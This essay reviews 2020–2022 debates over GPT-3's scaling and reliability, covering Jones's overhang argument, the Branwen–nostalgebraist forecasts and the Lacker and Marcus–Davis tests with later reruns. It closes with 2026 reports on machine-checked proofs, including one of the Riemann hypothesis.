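The best-known expression of alarm was *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, published in late July by Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London. Jones used "overhang" for a period in which people could already build a transformative AI but had not realised it. Jones thought GPT-3 might end such a period by prompting companies like Google and Facebook to start projects a hundred times larger, "with timelines measured in months". The argument rested mainly on budgets. Jones put GPT-3's total cost at roughly $15 million, including staff, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent around $100 billion a year on research and equipment. They could afford a billion-dollar model if their executives wanted one. Jones also listed possible obstacles, including the conflict between the scaling laws and the difficulty of connecting hundreds of thousands of chips.

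One reader asked why Google, which had invented the type of network that GPT-3 used, had not already built such a model. Branwen answered that Google's researchers did not share OpenAI's belief in scaling, and that OpenAI's competitors, including Google, lacked "the courage of their convictions".

Some readers changed their expectations sharply. One commenter reported moving from a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years to a 50% chance within 10. Another, replying to nostalgebraist, raised their estimate of the chance that transformative AI was less than five years away only from about 20% to 30%. These anecdotes come from people who chose to comment on a site where many already took the possibility seriously. Jones dropped everything to work on AI safety because of GPT-3, but later described this reaction as an outlier and knew of nobody else who had done the same.

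### "Highly impactful, but banal"

In November 2021 the blogger, using the shortened name nost, published a fuller forecast, *larger language models may disappoint you*, most of it written in July. In it, nost (2021) agreed with Branwen that loss would keep falling, perhaps indefinitely, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of human abilities. But nost disagreed about speed, arguing that the important abilities might appear only after an increase in computing power that nobody could ever afford.

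In nost's view, greater size mostly made existing skills more reliable. GPT-3 could write sensibly for longer than GPT-2, but when it failed, it failed just as badly. In one sample, a summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore died and then appeared alive in a hospital wing, before the text turned into a cheerful review. nost also pointed out that on most of OpenAI's tests GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller. Either prompting failed to bring out much of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added very little. nost predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language, remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and perhaps become components of a more general system.

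The writer janus replied that small gains in reliability can produce sudden changes in what a model can do. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time will complete the task 0.003% of the time (0.9¹⁰⁰). At 99% per token it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Real errors are not independent and some can be repaired, but the calculation shows how steady progress in prediction can make a model useful for tasks it used to fail. Before publishing, nost had made a similar concession, acknowledging that early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, included tasks on which scores rose abruptly at around 100 billion parameters.

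### How the forecasts turned out

Branwen was right that larger models would keep improving but wrong about how companies would respond. The summary of *The Scaling Hypothesis* includes a sentence, written after the API opened, that calls it unlikely that GPT-3 would "kick off an 'arms race'". This looked correct at first. On 26 October 2020 Branwen noted that nobody had announced a comparable model even a tenth the size of GPT-3. The projects a hundred times larger that Jones had expected within months did not appear either, and nine months after publishing the post, Jones called it "pretty 'shrill'". By May 2022, when Branwen wrote *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and Google was making scaling a priority. Branwen still expected the largest companies to keep such models from the public for fear of bad publicity. ChatGPT, released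 that November, set off the race. In a later note, Branwen called this "the most important wrong prediction" in the review.

Computing power grew quickly during the race. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023 and much slower than the 3.4-month doubling in Branwen's footnote. An increase of 2.2 million times takes 21 doublings, which is six years if each takes 3.4 months and nearly 16 if each takes nine. Chip sales are only a loose guide to the size of a single training run, but they make the 2027 date for matching human prediction look much too early on Branwen's formula.

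Companies also learned to use computing power differently. Following OpenAI's scaling laws, Brown and colleagues had trained very large models on relatively little text, with only 1.7 tokens per parameter for GPT-3. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It beat DeepMind's Gopher, which was four times larger and had been trained with about the same computing power on much less text. At Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3 should have been trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly 12 times as many as it was. The result contradicts the idea that the number of parameters is what counts, and Branwen accordingly predicted in his 2022 review that models of GPT-3's type would stop growing in parameter count. But it strengthens the broader claim about computing power and data, because the 2020 curve had understated what a given amount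 of computing power could achieve.

Companies also began to train models further after they had learned to predict text, so the success of later models does not test scale alone. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that, when models were given instructions to follow, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned in this way, to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Developers have since added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, often in mathematics or programming, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

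How much this counts against Branwen depends on which claim is being tested. The success of these systems cannot show that a larger GPT-3 would have been enough. But Branwen's hypothesis allowed for any simple learning method applied at great scale, and the 2020 essay imagined a much larger model, trained on text, images and video, at the centre of a system that used reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks. In October 2025 Branwen added the comment "Roughly, yes" to that passage.

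Nostalgebraist's forecast about abstract reasoning in language models turned out to be wrong. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. But here too, we don't know whether scale would have led to this without reinforcement learning. Nostalgebraist was half right about fine-tuning. It became indispensable, but developers mostly use it to make one model good at following instructions in general, and users then describe their task in a prompt.

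## What GPT-3's mistakes showed: the sceptics' tests and later reruns

While most early users posted GPT-3's successes, the programmer Kevin Lacker looked for its mistakes. On 6 July 2020, a week before Shameem's layout generator appeared, he published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, which sceptics cited for months.

### Questions with no sensible answer

Lacker used the prompt that OpenAI suggested for questions and answers. It contained five factual questions, each followed by a correct answer in a full sentence.

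GPT-3 did very well on trivia. It placed Toledo in the northwest corner of Ohio and correctly identified Capablanca as the player who beat Lasker to become world chess champion. Lacker expected it to have more trouble with facts too dull for anyone to write down, so he asked which of two objects was heavier. GPT-3 got four out of five right, but it answered that a pencil was heavier than a toaster. It also failed to keep track of objects. When Lacker put two shoes in a box, added a pencil and took out one shoe, GPT-3 listed only a shoe as still in the box.

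The nonsense questions became the best-known part of the test. GPT-3 answered that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Asked who was president of the United States in 1620, it named James I, who ruled the English colonies there at the time. It never replied that a question made no sense or that it didn't know.

Lacker warned that a different prompt could change the results drastically. In OpenAI's prompt, every question was sensible and got a confident answer, so GPT-3 was most likely to continue with another one. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied on Twitter with a new prompt. The prompt introduced a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and gave two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then rejected questions like Lacker's.

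Arram Sabeti, who had posted the Harry Potter screenplay, tested a longer version of this prompt in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Most of the errors on sensible questions involved information it could not have had, such as the password to Larry Page's email. But GPT-3 also rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", and Sabeti noticed that both examples in the prompt beginning with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions fixed this. GPT-3 also rejected a question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows, apparently because it resembled the one about jumping to seventeen.

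Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. Davis (2022) tried a similar prompt on a later version, with "I don't know" as a third option. GPT-3 correctly treated a question about the prophet Amos's pet lobster as nonsense, but it did the same with a meaningful question about whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis ran only about two dozen questions and concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

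### Gwern's principle

Gwern Branwen had drawn a general rule from cases like Lacker's in a tweet that a reader copied into the MetaFilter discussion *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020) on 18 July: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A correct answer to a hard question shows that GPT-3 has the ability to answer it, but a wrong answer may be due to the prompt or the settings. Branwen reported eventually finding prompts that worked for the overwhelming majority of failures, and compared GPT-3 to a child taking an IQ test, who is unlikely to get a high score by accident but may easily get a low one by not cooperating.

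This is a good warning to testers but too strong as a rule. A right answer can be luck, especially when there are only two options. Failures also become informative once someone has tried many prompts. Branwen found this with parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. However many examples Branwen added, GPT-3 gave the two possible answers almost exactly equal probability, which is good evidence that it was not learning the task from the examples.

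Selection affected which mistakes people saw, as it had with the demos. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained that critics liked sharing bad samples even more than enthusiasts liked sharing good ones. The commenter added that GPT-3 can give the same wrong answer every time at temperature 0, even when the best of several attempts at a higher temperature would almost always be right.

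### Marcus and Davis

The most prominent criticism came in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, which MIT Technology Review published on 22 August 2020. Davis wrote it with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the founder of Robust.AI. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts.

In Marcus and Davis's first example, a thirsty person pours a glass of cranberry juice, absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice, cannot smell anything wrong because of a bad cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." They argued that GPT-3 had learned how people use words but nothing about the world. In their view, it wrote about death because similar phrases often follow sentences like these, a process they called "something like a massive act of cutting and pasting".

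The story may also have led GPT-3 to a wrong answer for a more ordinary reason. Writers seldom mention that a character cannot smell a drink unless something is wrong with it. The complete results, which Marcus and Davis published as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, fit this explanation. They had tried the same story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. At temperature 0, GPT-3's continuation put the drinker in hospital each time, and they marked all three as successes. But if the story leads to a bad ending whatever is in the glass, that ending is weak evidence that GPT-3 had learned that bleach is dangerous, so Branwen's rule can fail for successes too.

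Marcus and Davis also reported a version that worked. They introduced the story as a question about whether a mixture was dangerous and offered two answers, and GPT-3 correctly chose "This is a safe mixture". They expected defenders to say that GPT-3 therefore had the knowledge and that the wording had only confused it. They replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. They could recognise the good prompt because they already knew that grape juice is harmless, so someone who needs to find out whether a drink is safe can't choose a prompt that way.

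This reply separates two questions that the dispute often mixed up. The first is whether GPT-3 can do a task at all, which a single good prompt may settle. The second is whether it does the task reliably, which depends on how often it succeeds when people word the task in ordinary ways. Branwen was mostly concerned with ability, which is often enough for writing poems. Marcus and Davis had a strong case on reliability, but unreliable answers alone cannot establish their other claim, that GPT-3 had "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world.

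### What the 157 tests contain

Summers-Stay ran 157 tests. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3. If the game gave a reasonable answer, they dropped the prompt and kept no record of it. The list also includes near-duplicates and prompts with typos.

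The list is more useful for comparing settings. Summers-Stay ran 75 of the prompts twice, once at temperature 0 and once at a more random setting. Pairing the results gives this:

| Result | Number of prompts |
|---|---|
| Success at both settings | 18 |
| Success only at temperature 0 | 27 |
| Success only at the more random setting | 5 |
| No success at either setting | 25 |

GPT-3 succeeded on at least one of two attempts for 50 of the 75 prompts, but on both for only 18. The prompts are still a hard and unrepresentative selection, and some of the marking is severe. Marcus and Davis marked an answer wrong because it had a diner without a spoon ask to share a neighbour's, which they said nobody does. Even so, GPT-3 could handle far more of these prompts than it handled reliably.

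Two of the six failures printed in the article illustrate this. In one, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw. At the other setting it proposed taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. In the other, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. In the printed answer, GPT-3 switched to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, but at temperature 0 it wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which was also marked as a success. The article printed only the failures but linked to the full list, so readers could check.

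Of the remaining four questions, GPT-3 failed two at both settings. In one, it had a lawyer wear a bathing suit to court, and in the other, it failed to follow a conversation about buying Jack a top when he already had one. Summers-Stay ran only one trial of the question about clothes left at a dry cleaner's. In the grape juice question, GPT-3 treated the juice as fatal or at least suspicious every time, except in the reworded version.

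Tiny changes to the prompt could affect GPT-3's answers as much as the settings did. An extra space at the end of a prompt made it fail a sum about jurors, which it solved once the space was removed. In one of its more impressive successes, the prompt gave directions to an island and warned that a walker who saw a Masonic lodge had gone too far. The prompt then mentioned a building marked "Order of the Masons", and GPT-3 correctly wrote that the walker was in Gloucester and had overshot.

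### Running the failures again

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the six failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. His *My Bet* reports that it got four clearly right: the grape juice, the table, the dry cleaner's and the cigarette. He gave half a mark for the lawyer, who still wore the bathing suit but now prepared an apology to the court, and no marks for the reply about the top, which was that Jack "will like a bottom". On nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in an earlier article by Marcus, the new model got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is.

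Alexander saw a pattern in which Marcus presents a failure as a sign that AI lacks real understanding, and a larger model soon passes the same test. Alexander added that this did not prove Marcus wrong, since AI might still lack some deeper ability. The newer model had also received further training in following instructions, so size may not explain the improvement.

In the rerun, the newer model solved only one problem that the original GPT-3 had not, the dry cleaner's. The original had already solved the table and cigarette problems at the other setting, and the grape juice problem with a different prompt. The rerun is therefore weaker evidence of new ability than it seems. The newer model did solve all four problems with the original wording, which suggests it was more reliable, but four successes are too few to measure reliability.

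In his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer had risen, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he saw "zero qualitative change". Davis had rerun the full set of questions and found a much smaller improvement than Alexander had, with fewer absurd answers but also some that had got worse. Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures and so could not have noticed answers getting worse. Retesting only failures also exaggerates progress. Without any change to the model, GPT-3 succeeded at temperature 0 on 27 of the 52 prompts on which it had not succeeded at the more random setting in 2020.

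New failures were still easy to find. Davis asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, adding "Let's think step by step", a phrase known to improve GPT-3's reasoning. The answer was nine months, the time needed for a new cow to be born. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected them to. But he doubted that such mistakes showed that the models lacked some faculty. He put the questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73%, compared with GPT-3's 63%.

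### Had OpenAI patched the answers?

The economist Gary Smith suspected that people were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand. In January 2022 he asked it whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and one of its four answers was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" In March it advised against doing so. Some vague answers to other questions became firm overnight. Smith knew that OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors and concluded that they were rewriting the answers. OpenAI denied this, and Smith accepted that he had been wrong. The contractors had helped produce training data for the new version of GPT-3. Because the software chooses tokens partly at random, the same model could also give a vague answer one day and a clear one the next.

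Marcus suggested, more plausibly, that OpenAI might have added published failures to its training data, which it kept secret. Alexander had tried to rule this out by testing a similar question alongside each original, and found no sign that the originals had received special treatment.

The same doubt arose in 2023, when a LessWrong user gave GPT-4 all 15 prompts from Alexander's post and judged every answer correct. The user reworded a couple of them, and GPT-4 did just as well. Another commenter noted that web pages about these failures mostly repeat GPT-3's wrong answers, so training on them would not obviously teach a model the right answers. This rerun also left out everything that earlier models had got right, but 15 correct answers out of 15 are unlikely to be luck. GPT-4 could handle these everyday situations, though people might find other failures.

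### Ability and reliability in 2026

Recent evidence on ability comes from much harder problems. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, produced with Anthropic's models, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the communities around Lean and its mathematical library have verified it. About 45% of the mathematics papers OpenAI released in October also came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

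Cutting and pasting is a poor description of systems that can do this. Marcus and Davis may still have been right about GPT-3, because developers have since changed both how the models are trained and the tools around them.

Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) he stressed that Alpöge had guided the models over several months. They had also relied on Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and few other fields have anything similar. The point about guidance applies less to OpenAI's October release, for which a model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The day after that release, Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that nobody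 knew the failure rate. The model solved or made progress on 372 problems, roughly 9% of the total. That is extraordinary for unsolved problems, but it made no progress on most of them.

Unreliable output matters less in mathematics than elsewhere. If a model writes 99 bad proofs and one good one, the proof checker Lean can reject the 99. This largely answers the objection that users can't tell in advance which prompt will work, because they can check the results afterwards without already knowing the answer. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

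Most questions have no such check, and on those Marcus's complaint has held up better than his examples. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, from 13 November 2026, Marcus acknowledged an argument that reliability was improving, but doubted that it would improve fast enough to justify the investment. After the Riemann proof, he still thought AI was not trustworthy enough for many applications. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported that AI tools might be inventing fewer facts, but that their remaining errors were harder to spot because they sounded convincing.
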